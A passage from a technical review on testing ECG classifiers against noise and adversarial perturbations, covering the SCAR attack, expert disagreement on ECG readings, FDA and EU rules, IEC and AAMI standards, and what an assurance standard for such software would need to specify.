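Wander of 0.1 mV at 0.3 Hz shifts the measured ST level by at most 0.019 mV, which matters only for borderline recordings. Wander of 0.5 mV at 0.5 Hz can shift it by 0.16 mV, enough to create or hide a diagnostic elevation in individual beats. A careful reader would look at several beats or ask for a new recording. The correct output for the altered trace is then "Cannot tell, repeat the ECG", which differs from the correct output for the original even though the heart is the same.

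### Changing too easily and not changing enough

A classifier can make two kinds of error when an ECG is altered. It can change its output even though the altered ECG is clinically equivalent to the original, or keep the same output even though the altered ECG should be classified differently. Attack studies on ECGs almost exclusively count the first kind.

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) drew attention to changes that classifiers miss. They built images that looked like one object but received exactly the same probabilities from a photograph classifier, over all 1,000 classes, as a picture of something else. They attribute this to the usual training loss, which does not reward a network for using every relevant feature once a few predict the label well. An ECG network that had learned to recognize heart attacks from one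 lead could similarly miss ST elevation in the others.

Training a classifier for robustness can make it miss more changes in the true class. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines ε\*(x) as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the true class of x. If a classifier's certified radius is larger than ε\*(x), some input within that radius of x belongs to a different class, and the certificate guarantees that the classifier misses the change. If the radius is smaller than ε\*(x), the certificate doesn't cover harmless changes larger than the radius.

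ST elevation is the difference between the J point and the baseline, so an L∞ perturbation can add 2ε by raising the J point by ε and lowering the baseline by ε. If the ST segments start flat, ε\* for ST elevation is therefore 0.05 mV in V5 and V6, where the criterion is 0.1 mV. No classifier that applies the criteria correctly can have a certified L∞ radius above 0.05 mV on such a recording, and one that must also report ST depression is limited to 0.025 mV. Both limits are too small to cover baseline wander of 0.1 mV.

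Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the effect on handwritten digits. One published network came with a proof that it gave the right label for at least 87% of test images, even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof was correct, but it assumed that these changes didn't alter the true label. The researchers altered 100 digits within that limit and asked people what they saw. The network kept the original label for 96 of them, but its labels matched people's answers for only 63. On 50 digits that a researcher altered by hand, its labels matched people's answers 12% of the time.

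The researchers compared networks on digits altered within a limit of 0.3, keeping only those that people read differently from the originals. An undefended network agreed with the people on 33% of these digits, and a network trained on PGD with the same limit agreed on none.

Ordinary test data may not reveal the problem. A network can fit its training data while ignoring changes that matter, as long as the data contain no two nearby examples with different labels. ECG collections probably meet this condition, because different patients' beats don't line up in time. Two recordings with QRS complexes at different moments are about 1 mV apart in the L∞ norm, whatever their diagnoses, so training with ε = 0.1 mV would seldom require different labels for the same signal.

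The trade-off comes from the shape of the ball. A classifier that always matched the correct label would make neither error, and a distance that put every equivalent ECG closer than every non-equivalent one would remove the conflict. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a distance is as hard as classification itself, because anyone who had it could diagnose a new ECG by finding the nearest labelled example. A partial solution is easier, since a tester can at least exclude perturbations that move the ST level by more than a set amount.

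Training can also ease the conflict. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, measured both errors in a digit classifier. PGD training raised its accuracy on PGD attacks from 0% to 88.9% but cut its accuracy on digits with a changed meaning from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on both kinds of example together gave 79.0% and 71.0%, respectively. Ten people labelled the 500 examples whose meaning might have changed. When Rauter and colleagues instead trained an ordinary network on labels assigned by an algorithm, its accuracy on normal digits fell to 7.9%. Doing the same for ECGs would require cardiologists to label altered traces, which is expensive but feasible.

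### SCAR: a perturbation the size of a diagnosis

*SCAR*, a December 2025 paper by Shunbo Jia and Caizhi Liao, is the clearest ECG example of an attack that may have changed the correct answer. Their method finds a single perturbation to add to every patient's recording. The perturbation can reach 0.1 mV in the limb leads and V1, and 0.2 mV in V2 to V6. It must also be smooth over about 50 ms and keep its energy below 15 Hz.

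The comparison attack in the table had the same limits, but the researchers applied the filtering and smoothing only after computing the perturbation. The figures are the percentages of recordings on which each attack succeeded.

| Data | Network | SCAR | Comparison attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL | CNN used to build the attack | 82.46 | 80.27 |
| PTB-XL | ResNet | 58.09 | 16.60 |
| PTB-XL | Convolutional transformer | 30.95 | 34.78 |
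| CPSC 2018 | CNN | 29.20 | 25.26 |
| Chapman-Shaoxing | CNN | 35.38 | 31.12 |

The paper's text gives a success rate of over 90% at these limits, but its results show 82.46%. The attack had no target label, yet 90.2% of the successes were classified as "myocardial infarction". Jia and Liao explain that forging ST elevation was the easiest way to change the output.

The 0.2 mV budget equals the diagnostic threshold for ST elevation in V2 and V3 for men of 40 and over, and exceeds the one for women. In V4 to V6 it is twice the threshold. A perturbation that dips before the QRS complex and rises after it can elevate the ST segment by twice the budget relative to the preceding baseline, and this change is slow enough to fit within a 15 Hz limit. The perturbation set therefore contains changes that raise a flat ST segment to the diagnostic threshold in any lead, for patients of any age and either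 sex. If that happened, "myocardial infarction" was a reasonable reading of the altered trace and the one a cardiologist would have given.

According to the paper, cardiologists confirmed that perturbations within the limit looked like plausible disease, specifically ST elevation, without visible artifacts. The paper presents this as evidence that the attack would deceive a human reader, but it is also evidence that the original labels no longer fit the traces. The paper doesn't report the number of cardiologists, the number of traces or any measure of agreement, so the assessment is weak evidence for either conclusion. The structural similarity index stayed above 0.93, which shows only that the index can be high even when the ST level has moved.

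Other details suggest that the classifier did make mistakes. A single fixed perturbation can't follow every patient's heartbeat, and *SCAR* describes no step that aligns it with the beats. Suppose the perturbation rises every 0.8 seconds and the patient's heart beats every 0.9 seconds. The rise would come 0.1 seconds earlier in each successive beat, so it would fall on the ST segment in only one or two of the 11 beats in a ten-second recording. In the others it would distort the P wave, the QRS complex or the flat stretch between beats. Real ST elevation recurs in every beat, so a cardiologist who saw it in only one or two would suspect interference.

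The results on other networks also suggest classifier error. On PTB-XL, the attack changed the label to "myocardial infarction" on about 74% of all attacked recordings (90.2% of 82.46%). If most of these recordings now showed unmistakable signs of a heart attack, other competent networks should have detected them too. Yet the same perturbation changed the convolutional transformer's output on only 31% of recordings. The comparison attack caused errors in the original network almost as often as SCAR did, and the wrong labels were spread over several classes, which is hard to explain by one genuine change in the traces.

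My best reading of this evidence would put many recordings in each group, but the paper offers no way to count them.

Comparing the ST level of each altered recording with the criteria would distinguish them, and so would asking cardiologists to read the altered traces without seeing the originals.

Other methods produce the same mixture. *ExECG* (2026), a toolkit for explaining ECG models, altered a recording until a network's probability of atrial fibrillation rose from 0.0005 to 0.7712. Some of the changes were clinically relevant, but the altered trace also had more variable peak heights, which atrial fibrillation doesn't directly explain. The problem may grow as classifiers become more robust. In a simple theoretical model, *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) finds that attacks on an ordinary classifier exploit features irrelevant to the true label, while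 attacks on a robust one tend to change the true label.

### Being robust to added ST elevation

Jia and Liao also trained networks to resist the attack. A network trained on PGD was 90.2% robust to SCAR, while one trained on SCAR was only 2.98% robust to PGD. A network trained with a hybrid of the two methods was also 90.2% robust to SCAR, and its accuracy on unaltered recordings was 71.2%. Robustness presumably means the share of outputs that didn't change. It can't mean accuracy on all recordings, because the hybrid network would then be more accurate under attack than without one.

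A stable output is desirable only if the altered ECGs are clinically equivalent to the originals. If the network still outputs "normal" after 0.2 mV of elevation is added, it might also output "normal" when a blocked artery causes the same elevation. *SCAR* claims that the hybrid network learns to tell real disease from forgery, but it doesn't report how many genuine heart attacks the network still detects, which would be the most informative figure for a hospital.

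The claim could be true in a narrow sense. Because SCAR adds the same waveform to every recording, a network could learn to recognize and disregard that waveform while still responding to elevation that follows the heartbeat. This would protect against only one known forgery. Someone who edited each file separately could raise the ST segment in every beat, and a good enough forgery would be indistinguishable from the trace of a real heart attack. The patient's arteries would be healthy and the label "myocardial infarction" would be false, but a classifier that rejected the trace would have to reject real heart attacks too. Preventing such forgeries requires controlling who can change the file.

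### When experts disagree about the unaltered ECG

The definition of equivalence depends on what a competent reader should report, and competent readers often disagree. In *Human vs Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Coronary Occlusions in ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction* (Zimmerli, Dupre and colleagues, 2026), three interventional cardiologists, who treat blocked arteries with catheters, read 33 difficult ECGs and said whether they would send each patient for an immediate procedure. They all agreed on 18 ECGs and split two to one on the other 15, so on average two of them disagreed on about 30% of the ECGs. They recommended the procedure for 14, 21 and 17 patients, and found 8, 11 and 8 of the 13 blocked arteries, respectively.

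Other studies of suspected heart attacks have similar results. In *Physician accuracy in interpreting potential ST-segment elevation myocardial infarction electrocardiograms* (2013), McCabe and colleagues surveyed emergency physicians and cardiologists on 36 ECGs and found poor agreement (kappa 0.33). Akar, Kokulu and Sert reused those ECGs in *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (2026) and found a kappa of 0.40 among five emergency specialists and 0.09 among five residents. In a study by Tran and colleagues, as summarized by the University of Maryland School of Medicine, seven experienced interventional cardiologists read ECGs from 84 patients. The share of patients each would have sent for an immediate procedure ranged from 33% to 75%.

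These ECGs were hard cases, but physicians also disagree about more ordinary ones. In *Assessment of real-time electrocardiogram effects on interpretation quality by emergency physicians*, which covered 905 ECGs from emergency care, emergency physicians and cardiologists agreed on major abnormalities 66% of the time. Three physicians in *Deep learning-based analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms in school-age children* initially agreed on 71% of ECGs, and they most often missed abnormalities of the ST segment or T wave. *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information* also cites research in which most doctors, including many cardiologists, couldn't correctly identify a long QT interval.

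Readers may agree more when they know more about the patient. In *Acute Coronary Syndrome Risk Prediction Using Portable Cable-Free ECG Device*, Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.38 among readers who saw only the ECG and 0.51 in a panel that also knew the symptoms and risk factors. The panels were separate, so part of the difference may come from the readers.

Disagreement on this scale can hide the effect of a perturbation. If one of Zimmerli and colleagues' cardiologists read the originals and another read altered copies, about 30% of the answers would differ even if the perturbation did nothing. A study therefore needs control pairs in which both traces are unaltered. It also needs many recordings. If 30% of answers flip at random, equally often in each direction, measuring a net shift towards "heart attack" to within 5 percentage points takes about 460 pairs.

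Ghamizi and colleagues conclude from disagreement among radiologists that one physician may regard an altered image as adversarial while another regards it as legitimate. They suggest comparing a classifier's most probable labels with the experts' consensus. For ECGs, a tester could record what share of an expert panel would act on each trace, and call two traces equivalent if that share is nearly the same for both. A recording that splits the panel evenly would then have no single correct answer, before or after the perturbation.

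Specialists can agree unanimously about an ECG and still be wrong about the patient. According to Akar and colleagues, criteria based on millimetres of ST elevation identify only about 43% of blocked coronary arteries. In their study, Queen of Hearts, a network built to detect such blockages, found 23 of 24, while the specialists' majority vote found 16. The network also raised four false alarms among 12 patients without a blockage, compared with the specialists' one. If the network uses evidence that specialists don't see, a perturbation could remove that evidence and the specialists would still call the trace unchanged.

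### Diseases that readers can't see

This is the normal situation for low ejection fraction or pulmonary hypertension. Yang and colleagues, who studied low ejection fraction in children, took their labels from echocardiogram reports and assumed that their perturbed ECGs kept the same meaning. Their safeguards included the autoencoder and a term for cosine similarity, which measures how closely two signals match in shape, regardless of their overall height.

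Cosine similarity is a weak safeguard. For the simple ECG with 1 mV spikes, adding 0.1 mV of ST elevation to every beat still gives a similarity of 0.97 out of 1. The printed formula also has the wrong sign. It subtracts the similarity from a quantity that the attack maximizes, so the attack favors perturbed ECGs that are less similar to the originals. This may be a misprint, but the paper reports no reading or measurement of the perturbed ECGs to check whether they kept their meaning.

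Repeat recordings would provide evidence without visual judgement. If a technician records a patient twice, five minutes apart, the patient's ejection fraction will be practically the same both times. When a yes-or-no classifier gives different answers for the two recordings, exactly one answer must be wrong. If the answers differ for a share r of patients, the classifier's average error rate across the two recordings is at least r/2. We can calculate this bound without knowing which patients have the disease.

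The technician should remove and replace the electrodes between recordings, because placement changes the waveform in ways that readers often miss. In *Reliable Deep Learning–Based Detection of Misplaced Chest Electrodes During Electrocardiogram Recording*, 11 experienced physicians judged whether V1 and V2 had been placed too high, and were right 60% of the time. Existing archives are a poorer substitute for these repeat recordings, because a child's heart can change a great deal between visits. Yang and colleagues' training set, for example, has about 2.5 ECGs per patient, but they may reflect such changes.

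Pairing each ECG with an echocardiogram from the same day would make those later visits useful. If a patient's ejection fraction falls from 55% to 35% between two visits, the classifier's output should change, so we can use such patients to test whether it misses real changes. If the ejection fraction stays at 55%, the output should stay the same. Echocardiograms also have measurement errors, which matter most for patients near the cutoff.

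An echocardiogram describes the heart, however, and can't show whether an edited ECG file still contains the evidence. Testers could check by training a new network on perturbed recordings with the echocardiogram labels. If it performs as well on new perturbed recordings as the original network does on clean ones, the evidence has survived in most of them. If it does worse, the evidence may be gone or just harder to learn. This test works for random noise but can mislead with attacks, because an attack that pushes diseased and healthy recordings in different directions adds a clue to the label.

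Physical models of noise give a different kind of reason to treat two ECGs as equivalent. They can describe how a loose electrode or nearby wiring adds voltage to each lead, and how the recorder's filter then changes it. Such noise comes from outside the heart, so it can't change the disease, and sometimes the original signal can be recovered from the altered file alone. A narrow filter can remove mains hum, for example, with little loss of signal. The altered file must then still contain nearly all the features the network relies on, whatever they are, so a changed output can fairly be counted as the network's failure. This argument doesn't cover strong muscle noise, which a filter can't separate from the heartbeat.

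None of these methods shows what a pulmonary hypertension classifier should output for an ECG that an attacker edited to fool it. Repeat recordings don't contain such edits, and comparing the size of an edit with the difference between two repeats doesn't help, because a smaller edit could still erase the evidence of disease. If the classifier's original output was right, a changed output would be wrong about the patient, but it would remain unknown whether any classifier could have done better with the altered file.

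## What current device rules and standards require

US and EU rules for AI in medical devices don't list the perturbations that an ECG classifier must withstand or define the correct output for an altered recording. They leave most of these decisions to the manufacturer. Older technical standards for ECG machines include specific noise tests, but these check heartbeat detection and measurements such as QRS duration, not whether a neural network's diagnosis stays correct.

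### The US rule for software that flags heart disease

An FDA final order that took effect on 11 September 2026 added "cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software" to US regulations as 21 CFR 870.2380. The classification has applied since August 2023, as Blankenship reported in *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions* (2026). It began with Viz HCM, which looks for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. This type of software is in Class II, so makers must meet "special controls", requirements written for one type of device.

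The rule covers software that uses non-invasive measurements from routine care to suggest that a patient may have a particular heart condition and needs further testing. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM* sets out the special controls as the agency wrote them in 2023. The main ones for robustness are:

- The maker must test on real-world data that represent the patients, data sources and data quality likely in use.
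- The test data must come from at least three geographically diverse sites that supplied no training data.
- Important subgroups, including those defined by recording hardware, must be large enough for the maker to estimate performance in each.
- The maker must show that the output is consistent "over the full range of inputs".
- The maker must justify its performance goals in light of the risks of follow-up testing.
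- The software documentation must describe how recording hardware affects performance, how the software checks signal quality, and what protects the output from user error or component failure.

The labeling must also give the expected minimum performance and warn about recording conditions that may affect the result.

The requirement for consistent output comes closest to a robustness test, but the rule defines neither "consistent" nor "full range". One manufacturer could test for consistency by comparing sensitivity at low and high heart rates, and another by adding muscle noise at several levels. The rule specifies no perturbation bound (ε) or noise distribution, and it doesn't distinguish perturbations that should leave the output unchanged from those that should change it.

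It has no numerical pass mark either. In a test on 3,196 cases, Viz HCM flagged 68.4% of patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy and 0.9% of those without it. The FDA judged this acceptable for a rare disease that is hard to diagnose, but these figures aren't a minimum for other products.

The Viz HCM test also shows how much latitude the wording allows. All three test hospitals were in Massachusetts, two in the Boston area and one in Salem, yet sensitivity ranged from 57.5% to 73.9% across them. The study excluded ECGs with a corrupt lead, so its results don't apply to recordings with that fault.

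The rule excludes software meant to detect arrhythmias, the task in most published attacks on ECG classifiers. Other US regulations cover that software. The FDA's *Arrhythmia Detector and Alarm* guidance applies to devices that monitor an ECG and raise an alarm, and includes a section on performance testing. A separate regulation, reproduced in AGORA's *Electrocardiograph software for over-the-counter use*, covers consumer software that can help identify arrhythmias but isn't meant to diagnose them.

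In September 2026 the FDA also authorized Queen of Hearts for acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks. An emergency diagnosis fits poorly with 870.2380, which describes alerts during routine care, so its special controls may not apply. The lack of a rule about correct labels matters more here than for most ECG software, because a small perturbation can create or hide diagnostic ST elevation.

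### The FDA's draft guidance on AI

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that makers of all AI-enabled devices test their models' robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use", as appropriate to the risk. A loose electrode or a new model of ECG machine would presumably count as foreseeable. The draft doesn't specify how large the changes should be or how many errors are acceptable. Makers should set their own criteria for success before the study and justify them clinically.

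The draft covers deliberate changes separately, under cybersecurity. One of its seven examples of AI risks is "model evasion", in which an attacker crafts or modifies an input to make the model misclassify it. The draft doesn't limit the size of the change or specify what the attacker knows.

The draft has detailed recommendations on correct labels for ordinary test data. Makers should explain how they established the reference standard, how uncertain it is, and how much the clinicians who set it disagreed. The draft defines this standard as the best available truth about each "patient/case/record". If someone has added ST elevation to a healthy person's file, the correct label for the patient can differ from the correct label for the record, and the draft has no rule for choosing between them.

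Its advice on repeatability may be more useful for ECGs. It recommends repeatability and reproducibility studies where feasible, with clinical or simulated data. A study that records each patient twice would qualify, even for diseases that readers can't see in the trace.

The draft also covers population shifts. It recommends that test data generally come from sites not used in development, and that makers report results by subgroup, including by recording equipment. A monitoring plan might track changes in patient demographics, disease prevalence and input data after release. However, the FDA generally doesn't require such a plan for devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which relies on similarity to an existing device, unless the device's special controls include one, and the 2023 special controls for 870.2380 don't. Makers must still report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions,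 but a gradual loss of sensitivity could go unnoticed, and so unreported, for a long time.

None of these recommendations is binding, and the guidance is still a draft. The FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a log of the agency's device announcements, lists no final version up to 25 November. The guidance was not among the top-priority documents to finalize in the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, but Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalizing it is a top priority for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027.

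### AAMI's report on cybersecurity

Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act makes cybersecurity a legal requirement for "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Many ECG classifiers that receive files over a network would qualify. Makers must have processes that give reasonable assurance of security, but the law doesn't define an acceptable error rate on adversarial ECGs.

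Makers can also consult AAMI CR515:2025, a report from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation on cybersecurity for devices that use machine learning. In March, AAMI (2026) announced that the FDA had added the report to its database of recognized consensus standards. Recognition lets makers cite the report in their applications, but its use remains voluntary.

CR515 covers threats during data collection, design, deployment, use and maintenance. AAMI chose a short "consensus report" over a full standard because the threats were developing quickly. AAMI describes practical guidance in its announcement but mentions no perturbation set, rule for correct labels or pass mark.

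A cybersecurity review can reduce the risk of an attack without any of these. If a hospital's system checks that an ECG file hasn't changed since the machine saved it, an attacker can't alter the file undetected, even if the classifier is fragile. The check doesn't protect against muscle noise or a signal injected at the electrodes, because the machine would save the disturbed recording as genuine.

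### Tolerances and noise tests for ECG machines

The standards for ECG machines are much more specific. IEC 60601-2-25, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electrocardiographs, including those that measure the waveform automatically. The 2011 edition limits the machine's own noise to 30 µV from lowest to highest point. An L∞ attack with ε = 10 µV spans at most 20 µV, so a machine that meets the standard may add more noise than the attack does. (The attack is still far more dangerous to a classifier because it isn't random.)

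The standard allows automated amplitude measurements an error of 25 µV on waves of up to 0.5 mV, tested on artificial signals with known values. A machine could therefore report an ST elevation of 0.22 mV when the true value is 0.195 mV and still be within tolerance, even though the diagnostic limit for a 45-year-old man in V2 and V3 is between these values.

Duration measurements have separate tolerances for real ECGs. The reference values come from the Common Standards for Quantitative Electrocardiography (CSE) project, in which cardiologists helped mark where each wave starts and ends.

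| Measurement on real ECGs | Largest allowed average error | Largest allowed standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| P wave duration | 10 ms | 15 ms |
| PQ interval | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| QRS duration | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| QT interval | 25 ms | 30 ms |

These limits apply to a collection of recordings, so individual errors can be larger. A machine would pass if its QRS errors were normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 ms. About 5% of its errors would still exceed 20 ms, and a 20 ms error could cause a normal duration of 105 ms to be reported as an abnormal 125 ms.

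An earlier standard for analysing electrocardiographs, IEC 60601-2-51 (2003), which the 2011 edition replaced, also had a noise test, and makers have continued to publish results from it. The maker runs ten CSE recordings through the machine without added noise, then repeats the test with each of three disturbances:

- high-frequency noise of 25 µV
- mains hum of 50 µV from lowest to highest point
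- baseline wander at 0.3 Hz, 1 mV from lowest to highest point.

The maker then reports how much the P wave duration, QRS duration and QT interval changed. This is close to a complete threat model because it specifies the perturbations and treats the measurements from the clean recording as correct. But it sets no limit on the size of the changes and requires only that the maker disclose them.

The test also leaves out the ST level. Wander of this size and speed can shift the J point by up to 0.094 mV relative to the baseline 100 ms earlier, which is nearly the diagnostic limit for ST elevation in most leads. A machine could keep every duration stable and still report false ST elevation.

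A neural network that predicts structural heart disease directly from the waveform may not measure any of these durations. The tolerances then apply to the machine that recorded the ECG, or to measurements the network receives as extra inputs, but not to the network's output.

### Standard databases for rhythm software

ANSI/AAMI EC57 describes how to test software that detects heartbeats, arrhythmias and ST changes. IEC 60601-2-47, the standard for ECG recorders that patients wear for a day or more, uses much the same method. The maker runs the software on reference databases, including the MIT-BIH arrhythmia database, and compares its output with the expert labels beat by beat. A detected beat counts as correct if it is within 150 ms of a labelled one. The maker reports the share of labelled beats that the software found and the share of its detections that were correct.

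The EC57 databases include the MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database, which has six levels of electrode motion noise and beat labels copied from the clean ECGs. EC57 therefore specifies both a noise source and the correct labels for noisy recordings.

The scores can overstate how well software performs under noise because they also count clean signal. The noise starts after five minutes and alternates with clean signal every two minutes. EC57 leaves the first five minutes out of the score to give the software time to adapt, and about 13 of the remaining 25 minutes are noisy. Software that finds every beat in the clean stretches and 80% in the noisy ones would score about 90%.

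All the noisy recordings also come from only two original ECGs. A classifier could score perfectly on both and still fail in up to 78% of patients, at 95% confidence. Anyone can download the MIT-BIH recordings, and the scores mean little if the manufacturer used those recordings for training.

EC57 standardizes how manufacturers test their software and report the results, but sets no minimum score. It doesn't cover conditions such as low ejection fraction, and the noise it uses is not designed to fool the software. IEC 80601-2-86, a joint project of IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is meant to combine the separate equipment standards for electrocardiographs, monitors and portable recorders.

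### The EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 24029-2

Article 15 of the EU AI Act addresses attacks more explicitly than the other legal texts. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in the environment where they operate. Where appropriate, their protections must also cover "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

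The article doesn't define an appropriate level or limit the size of those inputs. Makers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but don't have to declare its accuracy under attack. Under the article, the European Commission must encourage later work on benchmarks and test methods.

The EU AI Act classes AI software as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's approval under EU device law. Most software that helps diagnose disease from an ECG needs this approval. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied its high-risk duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest. In either case, Article 15 does not yet bind makers of ECG classifiers in December 2026.

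The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires software to be repeatable, reliable and effective for its intended use. It also requires manufacturers to manage risks, including those to information security. Like the US special controls, these requirements could justify a noise test or an attack test, but they don't specify either.

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to assess neural networks with formal methods, including some related to interval bounds. A manufacturer can use these methods to prove properties such as stability, which is the standard's equivalent of a certificate over a perturbation set.

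The standard applies to neural networks in general, so the user has to choose the set of perturbations. A maker could choose an L∞ ball of 1 µV and validly prove stability, but the result would have almost no clinical value. A ball of 0.1 mV would be too large, because it includes diagnostic ST elevation. Following the standard makes the proof more credible, but it does not make the choice of set more credible.

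### Coverage compared

The older ECG standards come closest to a full threat model because they specify both the noise and the correct answer. The newer AI rules cover more kinds of software and more causes of error, but much more vaguely. The entries for CR515 are based on AAMI's description of it.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Perturbation set | Correct output afterwards | Pass mark |
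|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR 870.2380 | Binding | None, only the "full range of inputs" | Not specified | Maker justifies its own |
| FDA draft guidance on AI | Draft, not binding | None, only foreseeable changes and model evasion | Not specified | Maker justifies its own |
| AAMI CR515:2025 | Voluntary, FDA-recognized | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| IEC 60601-2-25, with the 2003 noise test | Voluntary | Three kinds of noise at fixed levels | Same durations as without noise | Only for measurements without added noise |
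| ANSI/AAMI EC57 and IEC 60601-2-47 | Voluntary | Recorded electrode motion noise at six levels | Beat labels from the clean ECG | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Adopted, not yet applicable to medical devices | None, only adversarial inputs in general | Not specified | "Appropriate level" |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Voluntary | User chooses | Unchanged, if the user tests stability | None |
| **Missing from all of them** | – | Deliberate changes to an ECG, with a size limit | A rule for changes that alter the diagnosis | A maximum error rate under perturbation |

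## What an assurance standard would need to specify

An assurance standard for ECG classifiers would need to specify which perturbations to test, which output is correct after each one, and how many errors are too many. Makers can already argue that their software is safe by writing a safety case, also called an assurance case, which sets out a claim, the conditions under which it holds and the evidence for it. But the safety case format doesn't cover these three points, so makers must decide them themselves.

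### Safety cases for medical machine learning

The most detailed method is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides it into six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Its main example is a self-driving car that must detect stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of camera frames. Engineers translate this requirement into a minimum score for the network, and domain experts list the conditions in which the network must still reach that score, such as four levels of fog.

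Developers have also applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, and to software that helps diagnose prostate cancer. Clinical use of the cancer software showed that the diagnosis could be right even when the software marked too little of the tissue, a hazard the original analysis had missed. *Review of the AMLAS Methodology for Application in Healthcare* (2022) found the method useful but called for extra guidance for medicine. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* now advises makers to start from hazards in the whole clinical pathway. It also recommends that clinicians help set requirements, check the data and test the installed system.

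Other methods cover parts of the argument. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) works through an assurance case for software that predicts blood glucose, with separate requirements for performance and robustness. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) combines robustness checks with an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use, to support claims about the probability of failure. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts evidence into types. Attacks on an ECG classifier would count as empirical evidence, cardiologists' readings as expert-derived evidence, and monitoring after release as operational evidence.

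The robustness requirements in the AMLAS example only cover whether the network keeps giving the right answer as conditions get worse, such as when a stop sign is in fog. This leaves a gap for ECGs, because some changes to an ECG alter the right answer. The NHS guidance allows makers to add further types of requirement, so a rule that the output must change in these cases would fit into the existing structure. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* also notes that AMLAS doesn't fully cover how clinicians respond to the output.

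### When the output must hold and when it must change

Let A(x, c) again be the right reading of recording x for a patient with characteristics c. A standard needs two requirements for a classifier f that reads the original correctly:

- If A(x + δ, c) = A(x, c), then f must give the same output for x + δ as for x.
- If A(x + δ, c) ≠ A(x, c), then f must change to the output that is right for x + δ.

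A heart-attack notifier that never raises an alert meets the first requirement perfectly. A notifier that reads ordinary ECGs well but ignores ST elevation in certain leads also meets it, and only the second kind of test would expose that flaw.

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. It checks how the output changes when the input changes, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer for each patient. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (Wu, E and Chen, 2026) proposes relations of both kinds for intensive care. For example, changing the recorded type of intensive care unit should leave the predicted risk of death unchanged, while a higher lactate level should never lower it.

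Wu and colleagues tried five relations on three heart disease models that read tables of patient data, not waveforms. The models had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, yet adding ST depression lowered the predicted risk for 77% to 87% of the 61 test patients. Reversed labels may explain this. The dataset's documentation lists 139 of its 303 patients (46%) as having heart disease, but Wu and colleagues give 54.5%, which is close to the share without it. If the labels were reversed, the models were predicting the absence of disease and had learned the right relationship. A test of direction can reveal such a mistake, but AUROC can't, because reversing every label in both the training and test data leaves it unchanged. The pilot may therefore be stronger evidence for the method than Wu and colleagues realized.

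One of Wu and colleagues' five relations would be wrong for a heart-attack notifier. It requires the prediction to stay the same when the patient's recorded sex changes, but the ST-elevation limits for leads V2 and V3 depend on sex. For the intensive care models, Wu and colleagues plan to have two or three physicians review each relation, and to revise or drop any with less than 80% agreement, which with so few reviewers means any without unanimous support. An ECG standard would need a similar review.

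### The clauses

An assurance standard would need to specify the classifier's intended use and the harm of each type of error, because the percentage of outputs that change doesn't distinguish missed heart attacks from false alarms. Suppose a tester perturbs 1,000 ECGs, 50 of them from patients with heart attacks, and 20 outputs (2%) from a classifier that flags heart attacks change from right to wrong. The perturbations could have made the classifier miss 40% of the heart attacks, or raise false alarms for about 2% of the other patients.

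False alarms and missed cases are already common without perturbations. In *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, 118 of 304 emergency call-outs at one hospital were false alarms, and the usual ST-elevation criteria identified only 68.3% of the true cases. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* describes a registry of 1,032 patients in which an AI reading, applied afterwards, raised sensitivity from 71% to 92% and cut false activations from 41.8% to 7.9%. If noise lowered the software's sensitivity by 5 points, about a quarter of the sensitivity gain would be lost.

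A standard would need to specify where in the signal chain a perturbation is applied and in what units. Testers of ECG machines can supply artificial waveforms as an analogue voltage or as digital data, according to MEDTEQ's *IEC 60601-2-25 Overview of CTS, CSE databases*. The digital route bypasses the machine's input circuits, so the two tests can give different results. In a recording used by *Myocardial infarction evaluation from stopping time decision toward interoperable algorithmic states in reinforcement learning*, 28 file units equal 0.15 mV. An attack with ε = 10 in those units would change samples by up to 54 µV, more than five times the 10 µV that Han and colleagues probably meant by the same number.

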